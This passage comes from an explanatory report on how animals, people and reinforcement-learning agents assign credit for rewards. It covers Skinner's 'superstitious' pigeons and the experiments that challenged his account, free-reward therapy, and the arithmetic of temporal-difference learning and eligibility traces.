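# How learning agents come to associate reward and punishment with the wrong actions

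## Background: learning from what follows an action

Animals, people and many computer programs learn from consequences. They tend to repeat an action when something good follows it, and to stop when something painful does. This works without anyone explaining anything to the learner, but the learner has to guess what caused the reward. If several things happened just before the reward, it may learn to repeat one that had nothing to do with it. The best-known example is B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed odd rituals while a feeder ran on a timer. A gambler who wears a lucky shirt has probably made the same kind of mistake.

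### Two kinds of conditioning

Psychologists divide this sort of learning into two kinds. In one, classical conditioning, a cue comes to predict an outcome. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov started a metronome shortly before feeding a dog, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the ticking alone. The food came no matter what the dog did. The dog had learned a relation between two events in its surroundings, the ticking and the arrival of food.

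In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the outcome depends on what the learner does and strengthens or weakens the action before it. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, clawing at a loop of string. A cat would scrabble at everything until it hit the loop by accident. Over repeated trials, the useless movements dropped out and escape times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to six or seven. Ending or preventing something unpleasant can also strengthen an action, as when a child who hates fireworks learns to put on headphones.

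The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. An animal in a classical experiment is always doing something when the food arrives, and the experimenter can't easily stop the food from strengthening that behavior.

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) describes both kinds of conditioning as early attempts to model learning by association, in which experience gradually forms and adjusts links between things. Rothschild argues that the success of modern AI gives this old idea modest support, but grants that AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters and use learning rules with no known counterpart in biology. A finding about pigeons is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a program, but it still has to be tested.

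### Reward, value and surprise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how programs learn from consequences, and its vocabulary works well enough for animals too. The learner, or agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a reward signal that indicates how good or bad the present moment is. The signal is a number in a program, and pleasure or pain in an animal. A punishment is a negative reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's aim as learning a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

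Because the agent's goal is to maximize total reward, the immediate reward can be a poor guide. A value function is the agent's learned prediction of the reward still to come from a situation, an action or a plan. For someone with a toothache, sitting in the dentist's chair has low reward but high value, because treatment should relieve the pain. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The distinction matters here because the agent receives reward directly but has to estimate value, and its estimate can be wrong.

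Prediction error is the difference between the reward an agent receives, or newly expects, and the reward it had predicted. If a rat predicts 0.2 of a pellet after pressing a lever and gets a whole one, the error is +0.8, and its next prediction rises. If the rat had fully expected the pellet, the error would have been zero. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that an outcome with no error teaches nothing further, whatever its value. Newly expected reward counts because a signal that reward is coming can take the place of the reward in this calculation. Pavlov's metronome raised the dog's expectation of food before any food appeared.

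The last two terms concern comparison. A baseline is the average or expected reward that the learner subtracts before it credits an action. What remains is the advantage: how much better the action did, or how much better the learner expects it to do, than the baseline. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ for the total to expect from the situation under the agent's usual behaviour. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) then gives the advantage as

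$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Subtracting a baseline can keep a learner from favoring an action because of luck. Suppose that every action in some situation earns exactly 10. A learner that uses the raw reward will strengthen whichever action it took, in proportion to 10. On average these changes cancel, because making one action more probable makes the others less so. But over a few dozen trials, an action chosen early by luck can become more probable than the rest, and so be chosen and strengthened more often. With a baseline of 10, the reward minus the baseline is zero, so no action is strengthened. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general result that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the situation leaves the average change to the policy the same and can reduce the variance of the changes from trial to trial.

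### The credit assignment problem

When a reward or punishment arrives, the learner has to decide which earlier actions, cues or thoughts to strengthen or weaken. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a toy task in which the agent picks one of two actions at each step. Its first choice alone determines whether it ends up at the one place that earns a reward of 1. The later choices are closer in time to the reward but don't affect it, so a learner that credits its most recent action credits the wrong one.

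Real tasks are harder than that. Feedback tends to be late and noisy, with little information about its causes, and Pignatelli and colleagues write that these conditions make lucky outcomes hard to distinguish from earned ones. An outcome can also have a very large number of possible causes. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys credit assignment in language models (the programs behind chatbots) and cites one set-up in which agents working on software problems averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or word fragments, per task. In work of this kind, the only feedback is often whether the whole task succeeded or failed, and the credit or blame has to be divided among all the steps.

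Although the problem is old, researchers have not settled on a definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen paraphrases of Minsky's question and find that they agree informally but leave the mathematics open. In practice, researchers mostly use the value of an action as a stand-in. Zhang more exactly defines credit as the difference in average reward between taking the action and taking some alternative in the same situation, with the same rules governing everything that follows. The result depends on the alternative. Pressing a lever with a paw may be worth a great deal compared with sleeping, but nothing compared with pressing it with the nose.

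Most learners can't compare the result of an action with what would have happened if they had acted differently. An animal lives through each moment only once, so it has to rely on clues, mainly how soon a reward follows an action and how reliably it does.

### Contiguity and contingency

Contiguity is closeness in time between an action or cue and an outcome. Contingency is how much more or less likely the outcome is when the action or cue is present than when it is absent. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* expresses contingency on a scale from +1 to −1. Causes often have quick effects, so contiguity and contingency usually occur together and are easy to confuse.

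A feeder in a rat's chamber drops a pellet every sixty seconds, whether or not the rat presses a lever. If the rat presses at the fifty-ninth second, food arrives one second later. The press and the food have high contiguity but zero contingency, because the pellet would have come anyway. Reward that arrives regardless of what the learner does is called response-independent reward. If the timer is switched off and the lever instead delivers a pellet after a half-minute delay, every pellet depends on a press. But the rat may be grooming when the pellet drops, and grooming is then closer in time to the food than the press was.

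A baseline can keep the rat with the timed feeder from wrongly crediting its presses for the food. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, pellets that come without a press raise the value of the chamber itself. Once the rat expects food just from being in the chamber, a pellet after a press surprises it little, and the press gets little credit. But the rat has to learn this expectation. On its first morning it expects nothing from the chamber, so if the first pellet happens to follow a press, the full surprise can strengthen pressing.

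Psychologists long thought that pairing events in time produces learning. In the 1960s, Robert Rescorla argued that learning depends instead on contingency, or how much one event changes the probability of another. Gallistel (2025) recounts this history with approval in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*. People seem to use both timing and contingency. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, participants rated a cause as stronger when its effect followed more often and as weaker when the effect took a few seconds to arrive. The delay also made it harder for them to tell a more reliable cause from a less reliable one.

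Contiguity in time can be a useful clue to what caused an outcome. Gallistel imagines an animal that has sat in a chamber for six hours when a noise comes on, followed one second later by a shock. The animal has received one shock in 21,600 seconds in the chamber, but one shock in a single second of noise. Most people would conclude that this was not a coincidence, and they would often be right. But the same reasoning applies to anything else rare that began in that second. If the animal had also just reared up for the first time all day, the evidence would implicate rearing as strongly as the noise, and a single shock would not be enough to tell which one mattered.

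An agent can correctly associate a cue with a reward even if the cue, unlike an action, does not cause it, because prediction requires only a correlation. Pavlov's metronome did not cause the food, but the dog was right to salivate because the ticking predicted food. The dog would be wrong if the ticking and the food had coincided by chance over a few trials, or if it tried to start the metronome in order to be fed.

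### Three ways to learn the wrong thing

A learner can misbehave for several reasons, which people often confuse. Suppose a family wants its dog to stay quiet when the doorbell rings.

The family gives the dog a biscuit for staying quiet when the bell rings. One evening the bell rings, and the dog spins around once without making a sound and gets its biscuit. The reward was correct because the dog was quiet, but the dog credits the spin and spins again at the next ring. This is misassigned credit, which means credit or blame given to something that did not cause the reward or punishment.

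Suppose instead that the family gives the dog a biscuit each time it stops barking. The dog gets nothing for staying quiet, so it learns to bark and then stop. It has credited the biscuit to the right behavior, but the family is rewarding something it never wanted.

Or suppose that for a month the family sensibly rewards the dog for keeping quiet when the bell rings, but their son happens to be standing in the hall every time. The dog learns to keep quiet when the boy is in the hall, a rule that fits every ring it has heard. When term starts, the boy is at school and the dog barks at the postman. This is wrong generalization, in which an agent learns a rule that fits all of its training experience but fails later.

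Crediting the spin and crediting the boy's presence are similar errors, but the dog has different evidence about each. On other evenings it will be quiet without spinning and still get a biscuit, so it can correct the first error if it learns well from experience. The boy was there throughout the month of training, so the dog could not distinguish "quiet at the bell" from "quiet when the boy is there" unless the bell also rang in his absence.

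These categories overlap. One could fairly say that the boy got credit because he was present every time a biscuit was. A reward can become faulty in a similar way, when the person or system that gives it learned to judge from examples in which good work and some surface feature occurred together. This report is about misassigned credit, and it covers faulty rewards and wrong generalization only where a correlation in experience causes them.

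In the case of the spin, the mistake is in the learner's value function, which now contains the prediction that spinning will bring a biscuit. Some learners keep no explicit predictions and adjust their policy directly, so the false prediction is implicit in their tendency to act as if spinning brought biscuits. The pleasure of the biscuit can't be mistaken, and neither can the pain of a shock, because neither feeling includes a belief about its cause. The badly chosen reward is wrong only by the family's standard, since the dog that barks for its biscuits predicts them quite accurately.

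## Animals and people who learn from accidental rewards

In a 1948 experiment, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons on a timer, regardless of what they did. He concluded that each feeding had strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing. If he was right, the experiment is a nearly pure case of misassigned credit. Researchers who later recorded pigeons more carefully saw much of the same behavior, but most doubt his explanation.

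### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper within reach and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counterclockwise, making two or three turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum. One made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had seen none of these movements to any noticeable degree before the feedings began.

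Skinner explained these behaviors with a feedback loop. Suppose a bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears. The food makes the bird turn more often, so it is more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears, and that feeding strengthens turning again. Some turns bring nothing, and some food arrives when the bird is doing something else, but Skinner thought the gains would outweigh the losses if the feedings came close enough together.

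Skinner found 15 seconds between feedings very effective and a minute much less so, and he gave two reasons. Just after eating, pigeons behave much alike, standing near the hopper and facing its wall. Ten seconds later they may be anywhere, so a bird is less likely to be repeating what it did before the first feeding when the second one comes. A long interval also leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the response. But once a bird had acquired a response, Skinner could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the response persisted.

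Skinner's only measurements came from one bird that he fed once a minute. Its response began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. Over many hours the movement grew until the whole body turned, and it eventually became a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded the hops with a pressure-sensitive drum under the bird. The bird would wait 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then hop rapidly until the food came. When Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, a decline psychologists call extinction. He turned the feeder back on, still regardless of what the bird did, and the hopping returned. After a second extinction he turned it on again, and this time the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping. We would expect such a switch if chance determines which response the bird learns.

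Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He granted that the bowler's twist comes from movements that really do redirect objects, so accidental reward explains why the twist persists but not why the bowler twists rather than stamps. He thought the pigeons were different because each bird had its own movement, so no built-in tendency seemed to determine which movement it made.

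That inference needs better records than Skinner published. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's report omits, among other details, the number of sessions and how close in time each response came to the food. The second omission is serious because Skinner's explanation requires that the turning bird was turning when the hopper appeared, and a reader can't tell whether it usually was.

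### What pigeons do between feedings

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded what pigeons did throughout the interval between feedings. They gave four pigeons food regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about eight seconds. An observer pressed buttons to log which of 16 activities the bird was doing from second to second. The birds had between 72 and 137 daily sessions, with 64 feedings in each.

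Each bird settled into a routine with two parts. Soon after eating, it might turn in quarter circles, flap its wings, peck at the floor or sidestep along the wall. These interim activities, as Staddon and Simmelhag called them, varied from bird to bird. On the 12-second schedule, the bird switched to a single activity about six to eight seconds after the last feeding and usually kept it up until the food came. This was the terminal response, and all four birds eventually had the same one, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

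Accidental reward doesn't explain either part of the routine well. The interim activities rarely occurred close in time to food, so food had little chance to strengthen them directly. They were often the most striking things the birds did, especially early in training, and Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that Skinner sometimes counted them as superstitions. The terminal response did occur close in time to food, but accidental reward should have produced different terminal responses in different birds.

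How pecking began is even harder for Skinner's account to explain. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. Food followed this activity more often than any other, so by Skinner's reasoning the birds should have done it more and more. Instead, they abruptly stopped and began pecking. One bird did not peck the wall in its first seven sessions, which included more than 400 feedings, but pecking became its main response in the eighth. No bird that began pecking ever changed to another terminal response. Food could have strengthened pecking once it appeared, but contiguity can't explain why a new action replaced one that food had already followed hundreds of times.

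Staddon and Simmelhag explained the pigeons' behavior mostly by classical conditioning. The time since the last feeding can serve as a cue, as Pavlov's metronome did, and a pigeon that expects grain pecks as it would at grain. Results from the irregular schedule gave some support to this. The schedule happened to include no interval between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food before 21 seconds. Two of the birds pecked somewhat less during that gap, which suggests that their pecking followed the likelihood of food at each moment.

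If so, the pecking bird may have been no more mistaken about causes than Pavlov's salivating dog was.

Staddon and Simmelhag did not claim this covered every case. One bird kept its head in the feeder as its terminal response until they changed its schedule, and other laboratories had seen responses other than pecking persist for long periods. It was also unclear why a bird expecting grain would peck at a wall.

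### Tests of the accidental-reward account

Other animals had already shown that food-related behavior can take over even when it brings no reward or loses the animal food. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned a task for food and then began to do it worse. In Steele's summary, a raccoon that had learned to deposit a coin for food spent its time "washing" the coin instead, as raccoons do with food. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Accidental reward can't explain it, because washing the coin delayed the meal. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, whose pigeons kept pecking a lighted key that signaled food even though each peck turned off the light and canceled that feeding.

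Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, applied this idea to Skinner's own procedure in nine experiments. In the first, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds in a large chamber. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. Then they returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed and swung their heads, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it with their feet until the next feeding. All four behaved in nearly the same way, starting within the first two days.

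This pattern includes much of Skinner's list, such as the turning, the stepping and the pendulum motion. Timberlake and Lucas think he saw parts of one common pattern and recorded the differences between birds. Their own birds also differed, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more, so an observer who expected each bird to have its own superstition could have seen one in these differences.

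Timberlake and Lucas also tested whether accidental rewards could maintain an action that was already frequent. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, and after three days switched all four to free food. The birds were performing the trained action so often that it was very likely to coincide with food and so be maintained. It still declined rapidly, and the birds took up the usual behavior at the wall, although those that had learned to turn continued to move around more than the others. Timberlake and Lucas then repeated Skinner's extinction test with four birds. After 12 sessions without food, the birds stood almost motionless. When the free food resumed, they returned to the same wall behavior.

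Next, they made the food depend on the behavior, feeding a bird as soon as it had stayed close to the hopper for three seconds. If occasional accidental pairings with food had been sustaining the behavior, reliable pairings should have increased it considerably. There was no consistent change when the rate of feeding was held constant, though one of the four birds already spent so much time at the wall that there was little room for an increase.

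The last of these tests reversed the arrangement and withheld food if the bird was near the hopper. Four new birds still developed the wall behavior. One persisted, one soon began standing off to the side, and the other two did it less over several days, circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber instead. The consequences therefore mattered to most of the birds, but they replaced the wall behavior with activities already seen in pigeons fed regardless of what they did, rather than with arbitrary ones.

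These results also count against the simplest version of Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation, because the birds hardly ever pecked. When Timberlake and Lucas ran four birds for 50 sessions, two eventually pecked, in about a fifth of the observations. They concluded that regular feeding brings out a wider set of food-seeking behaviors, and that the surroundings help determine which ones appear. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads toward the ground, like pigeons looking for scattered grain. Timberlake and Lucas note that the behavior at the wall resembles a young pigeon begging for food, but they don't claim to know its function.

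### Replies in Skinner's defense

Skinner stood by the claim. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he calls the effect of accidental reward some of the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning. He suggests there that this may be why Staddon and Simmelhag challenged it, but he doesn't address what their birds did.

Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, offered a better defense. They tracked the heads of three pigeons by camera. Given free food every 15 seconds, all three behaved much like Timberlake and Lucas's birds. Eldridge and colleagues then taught the birds to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimeters across, near the back of the chamber, which none had done on its own. For a time the birds had to do this to get food, and then the food became free again.

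The wall behavior came back, but after eating, the birds still tended to head toward the place where the sphere had been and then return to the wall before the next feeding. Two of them were still doing this consistently after 20 and 33 sessions. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the food was accidentally rewarding the whole sequence, including the now pointless trip. The third bird's trips had almost vanished by the eighteenth session and then partly recovered over the next nine. This recovery is hard to explain if the trips were a fading leftover from training, though it comes from a single bird.

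They also answered the objection that the birds behaved too much alike. A bird near the hopper gets its food sooner and has longer to eat before the hopper drops. Every bird therefore has a reason to be at the wall when food is due, but earlier in the interval it can learn a useless behavior. This is plausible, but it explains where the birds stood better than why they bumped and scratched. It also doesn't explain why one of Timberlake and Lucas's birds kept going to the wall when being there made it lose food.

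Several older experiments also seem to support Skinner. Researchers taught pigeons to peck a key for food, then gave them food whether or not they pecked, and the birds kept pecking. In some cases, three earned rewards were enough to produce this effect. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) question this evidence because pecking fell in many of these experiments, often nearly to zero. Where pecking continued, colored or flashing lights had often accompanied the food, and a light paired with food can make a pigeon peck even without accidental reward.

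Pigeons can often tell whether they caused an event. In 1978 Peter Killeen lit a key that went dark either because the bird had pecked it or on its own. The bird then earned food by choosing one side key if its peck had turned off the light and the other if it hadn't. The birds chose correctly in 80 to 90 percent of trials. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the experiment with six pigeons and varied the event. The birds were most accurate when a light went out and least accurate when food arrived. They showed no general bias toward reporting that they had caused the event. Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that an animal may act superstitiously because something biases it, even though it can tell whether its actions caused the event. That conclusion is reasonable for the trials with lights, but Skinner's birds were getting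 food, the event these pigeons most often misjudged, so his birds may have been confused about what caused it.

### Free rewards in therapy

Therapists have tested Skinner's idea on a larger scale, mostly without meaning to. To reduce problem behavior such as self-injury, they often give a person attention, snacks or breaks on a timer. If accidental pairings readily created habits, this would be risky, because a treat would sometimes arrive just after the person had hit their head, and they would hit their head more often. Ingvarsson and Fernandez quote a colleague who recalled an audience member at a 1997 conference calling the method unrealistic, probably for this reason.

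The fear that treating people with free rewards would reinforce the wrong behavior has turned out to be mostly unfounded. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis in which the treatment reduced problem behavior by an average of 1.58 standard deviations, a large effect. They know of no applied study in which a person receiving the treatment developed a new superstitious behavior. Therapists have occasionally seen free rewards keep an existing problem behavior going, but this reversed quickly once the therapists withheld the reward for a few seconds after each instance of the behavior.

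In one study, three boys with autism and other developmental disabilities misbehaved to get out of tasks, and each outburst still earned them a 20-second break. The therapist also gave them a favorite snack and brief praise about every 15 seconds, whether or not they cooperated. Outbursts fell and cooperation rose. Researchers who recorded the timing found no sign that the snacks strengthened cooperation by happening to follow it, and problem behavior often drops immediately, before accidental pairings would have had time to accumulate. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think it more likely that food and attention prompt other behavior, such as turning toward the therapist, which leaves less time for problem behavior.

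They conclude that both laboratory and applied research give little support to accidental reward as an explanation. The applied evidence has a gap, however, because therapists usually record the problem behavior and a few alternatives, so they could miss a harmless new ritual.

Skinner's explanation still circulates. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) propose that the feeling of free will is a superstition of the kind he described. They treat his explanation of the pigeons' behavior as settled and do not discuss the experiments that followed it.

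### People and monkeys

Experiments on people have only occasionally produced superstitions. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that Ono (1987) gave 20 university students three levers to operate while rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, on a fixed or variable schedule, regardless of what they did. Three students developed consistent superstitious behavior.

If a reward automatically strengthened whatever came before it, we would expect more than three students to have been affected. Skinner might have replied that the intervals were too long, since a minute worked poorly even with pigeons. The three successes are also hard to interpret. A student who has just pulled the left lever twice and been rewarded can form a theory about left levers and act on it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider such self-made rules at least as plausible a cause as the accidental pairings. The behavior would then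 persist because of an idea the reward suggested, which simple reinforcement doesn't account for.

Monkeys also learn more than how often each choice was rewarded. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) used a task with seven items in a hidden order, from A to G. The learner sees two items and earns a reward for choosing the one that comes earlier. Before teaching the full list, the experimenters showed only F and G for a whole block of trials. F was always the correct choice in that block, so it was rewarded many times, even though it is the wrong choice against any item from A to E.

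F was the right choice each time, so these rewards were not accidental. But they were misleading, and a learner that only strengthened rewarded choices should have kept preferring F when the other items appeared. The macaques learned the whole list without disruption, and over many sessions they came to expect that an unfamiliar item would beat F. People, who were new to the task, favored F over unfamiliar items at first but lost the bias very quickly. Jensen and colleagues infer that the monkeys had learned something about how such lists work, beyond the value of each item. Such knowledge could protect a learner from a misleading run of rewards if it has met similar tasks before.

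### Can an accident create a habit?

An experimenter would need two things to show that accidental pairing had created a habit: a record of what each learner was doing just before its first few rewards, and evidence that different accidents had led to different habits. Skinner did not report what his birds were doing before those rewards. Staddon and Simmelhag recorded this, and their birds abandoned the action that had most often preceded food. Timberlake and Lucas gave two arbitrary actions a large head start, but neither became dominant.

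The clearest evidence that accidental timing matters comes from a two-button task that Ingvarsson and Fernandez also review. Pressing one button sometimes produced a reward, and pressing the other never did. Most people pressed both. A press on the useless button could come shortly before a rewarded press, and so shortly before the reward. When the experimenters required a delay between switching buttons and receiving a reward, people stopped pressing the useless button. Contiguity with the reward had probably sustained those presses, though Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that changing the rules may have had effects of its own. The mistake was also based on a real contingency, since pressing one button did produce rewards and people only gave some of the credit to the other.

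Accidental rewards have had only weak effects in experiments where no action actually earned a reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe one in which three of nine college students temporarily responded more when rewards came at random times, but none of the three did so again when the condition was repeated. The pigeons that kept visiting the invisible sphere did so for weeks, but they had learned to go there when visits earned food. So there is reasonable evidence that accidental rewards can prolong an action that earned rewards established, or strengthen a useless action alongside a useful one. No experiment described here shows convincingly that they can create a lasting habit without earned rewards.

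Pigeons may be poor subjects for testing whether accidental rewards create habits, because regular feeding sets off so much food-seeking behavior that it could keep such a habit from forming. A learner with no inherited response to its rewards would not have this interference. Skinner's hopping pigeon is also not fully explained. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that its change from hopping to walking was a change between two forms of the same food-seeking pattern. This is possible, but they relied on Skinner's description of one bird, and none of their own four birds made such a switch.

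## How timing decides which action gets the credit

Skinner's pigeons turned out to be a poor test of whether a reward strengthens whatever came just before it. But many learning algorithms work roughly this way, and some connections in the brain seem to follow a similar rule. Such a learner credits recent actions more than older ones, so it credits the wrong thing when the real cause acts slowly and something irrelevant happens in the meantime.

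### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton named in 1988, corrects a learner's predictions of reward during a task by comparing each prediction with the next one. The learner doesn't have to wait until the task is over and add up the reward. Similarly, someone who expects a parcel to be late can correct that prediction when the delivery van turns into the street, before the parcel arrives.

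Let $V(s_t)$ be the agent's value estimate for its situation at step $t$. One step later it receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, which may be zero, and is in a new situation with its own estimate. The prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are what the agent now has reason to expect, and the last is what it expected a moment ago. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

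$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves.

Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets a pellet worth 1. Set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.5, and start every estimate at zero. On the first trial, the change from tone to light produces no error, because both are worth zero. The pellet produces an error of 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the change from tone to light produces an error of 0.5, because the light is now worth 0.5 and the tone is still worth zero. The tone's value therefore rises to 0.25 before the pellet arrives. The pellet then produces an error of only 0.5 and raises the light's value to 0.75. After enough trials, both values approach 1 and the pellet produces almost no error.

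Credit therefore moves backward from the reward by one situation per trial. With ten cues in a row, the first would get no credit until the tenth trial. The same prediction errors can also train the agent's choices. If the outcome is better than predicted, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken.

### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace lets the learner credit many earlier actions at once. The trace is a number attached to each action. The learner sets it to 1 when it takes the action and multiplies it by a decay factor $d$ at every later step, so after $k$ steps the trace is $d^k$. When a prediction error $\delta$ arrives, the learner changes its value estimate for each recent action $a$ by

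$$\Delta Q(a) = \alpha\,\delta\,d^{k}.$$

Textbooks call the full method TD(λ) and write the decay factor as $\gamma\lambda$. The trace records only what the agent did and how long ago, so it contains no information about causes.

Suppose that a rat presses a lever and that the press causes a pellet to drop five steps later. The rat wanders about in the meantime, and one step before the pellet it scratches its ear. With a decay factor of 0.8, the traces are

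$$\text{press: } 0.8^5 \approx 0.33, \qquad \text{scratch: } 0.8^1 = 0.80.$$

The scratch gets about 2.4 times as much credit as the press. If the pellet is a complete surprise, with an error of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for scratching rises by 0.08 and the estimate for pressing by 0.033.

The rat can recover from this if it behaves differently on different trials. Suppose it fills each of the four steps between press and pellet with one of ten other behaviors, chosen at random. Those steps have traces of 0.41, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.80, which add up to about 2.36. Each of the ten behaviors therefore gets an average of about 0.24 per pellet, while the press gets 0.33 every time. The press, which is the true cause, gets the most credit on average, but the difference is so small that another behavior could easily get more by chance over the first few trials.

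A rat that habitually scratches after pressing has a harder problem, because scratching gets more credit than pressing on every trial. More pellets won't fix this. The rat has to scratch without having pressed, so that no pellet comes, the prediction error is negative, and the estimate for scratching falls.

### How long a trace should last

A short trace misses causes that act slowly, and a long one spreads the credit over more actions that didn't contribute to the reward. The table compares three decay factors. The last column gives the share of the total credit for one reward that goes to a cause five steps earlier, assuming the agent has taken a different action at every step for a long time.

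| Decay factor | Trace after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Share for a cause 5 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 4% |

With a decay factor of 0.5 the cause gets almost nothing. With 0.95 it gets a good deal, but so does everything else the agent did over the last few dozen steps. The traces of all past actions add up to $d/(1-d)$, so the cause's share is

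$$\frac{d^5}{d/(1-d)} = d^4(1-d),$$

which is largest when $d$ is exactly 0.8. For a cause $k$ steps back the best factor is $(k-1)/k$. So a learner could choose the ideal trace only if it already knew how long the cause takes to act, and even the ideal trace gives 92 percent of the credit to the wrong actions in this example. For a cause 20 steps back, the best it can do is give the cause about 2 percent.

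A learner with a short trace can still give an action strong credit for a delayed reward if a reliable signal comes between them. Suppose the feeder clicks as soon as the rat presses, and the pellet drops some time later. Once the click has come to predict food, it produces a prediction error one step after the press, and pressing gets the credit. Dog trainers use a clicker for the same reason.

### Delayed rewards in animals

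Animals learn most readily from quick rewards. Sho Yagishita's doctoral thesis, *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, cites older studies in which natural rewards worked well when they followed an event within four seconds. When experimenters instead stimulated the brain's reward circuit electrically, the strong effects came with delays of up to one second. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar finding that people who keep acting during a ten-second delay learn less than people rewarded at once.

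But animals can learn across much longer gaps. In 1990 Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson put rats and pigeons in chambers where pressing a lever or pecking a key produced food only after a delay, which in some conditions lasted 30 seconds. The animals learned to press or peck even though nobody had taught them to and no light or sound marked the delay to link the action to the food.

In 1992, Anthony Dickinson and two colleagues varied the delay between a rat's lever press and the food pellet it produced. Rats pressed less as the delay grew. They still learned when the delay was about half a minute, but showed little sign of learning when it was about a minute. They learned better with long delays if they had first spent time in the chamber without the lever or any food. A baseline expectation of food would explain this, because a rat that has sat unfed in the chamber expects little food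 there and finds a pellet more surprising.

These results establish that delay weakens learning without a sharp cutoff at a few seconds, but they don't give us a decay factor for rats. A rat in a bare chamber has few things to do, so fewer other actions compete for credit with a press from half a minute ago than would in a field. A rat may also press again during the delay, so the second press is closer to the pellet than the first. Some experimenters restart the delay at every press to rule this out.

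### Taste, sound and sickness

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that the kind of cue can matter as much as its timing. They let rats drink flavored water from a tube, and each lick set off a flash and a click at the same time as the taste. They then made some rats sick with X-rays or lithium chloride and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the taste separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been sick avoided the taste but drank readily when their licks set off the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

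An eligibility trace alone can't produce this result. The taste and the click came at the same time, so their traces should have been equal whatever happened next. The rats must already have been inclined to link tastes with sickness, and lights and sounds with pain from outside the body.

A model can represent this by multiplying each trace by a weight that depends on both the cue and the outcome. If taste has a weight of 1 for sickness and sound has a weight of 0.1, a taste from five steps ago, with a trace of 0.33, gets about four times as much blame as a sound from one step ago, with a trace of 0.80. Natural selection could plausibly have produced such weights, since bad food often makes rats sick and a click doesn't.

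The delay can also be far longer than with lever presses. In another experiment that year, Garcia and his colleagues made rats sick more than an hour after they had drunk something sweet, and the rats still learned to avoid it. Later experimenters got the same effect with delays of several hours. A fast-fading trace would be useless for learning to avoid poison, which can take hours to act.

Such a long window can also lead to mistakes. Suppose someone tries oysters for the first time at lunch and comes down with a stomach virus that evening. They may not want oysters again for years, even if they know about the virus. The built-in preference for tastes leads them to blame the oysters rather than the music in the restaurant, even though food didn't cause the illness.

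### Dopamine as a prediction error

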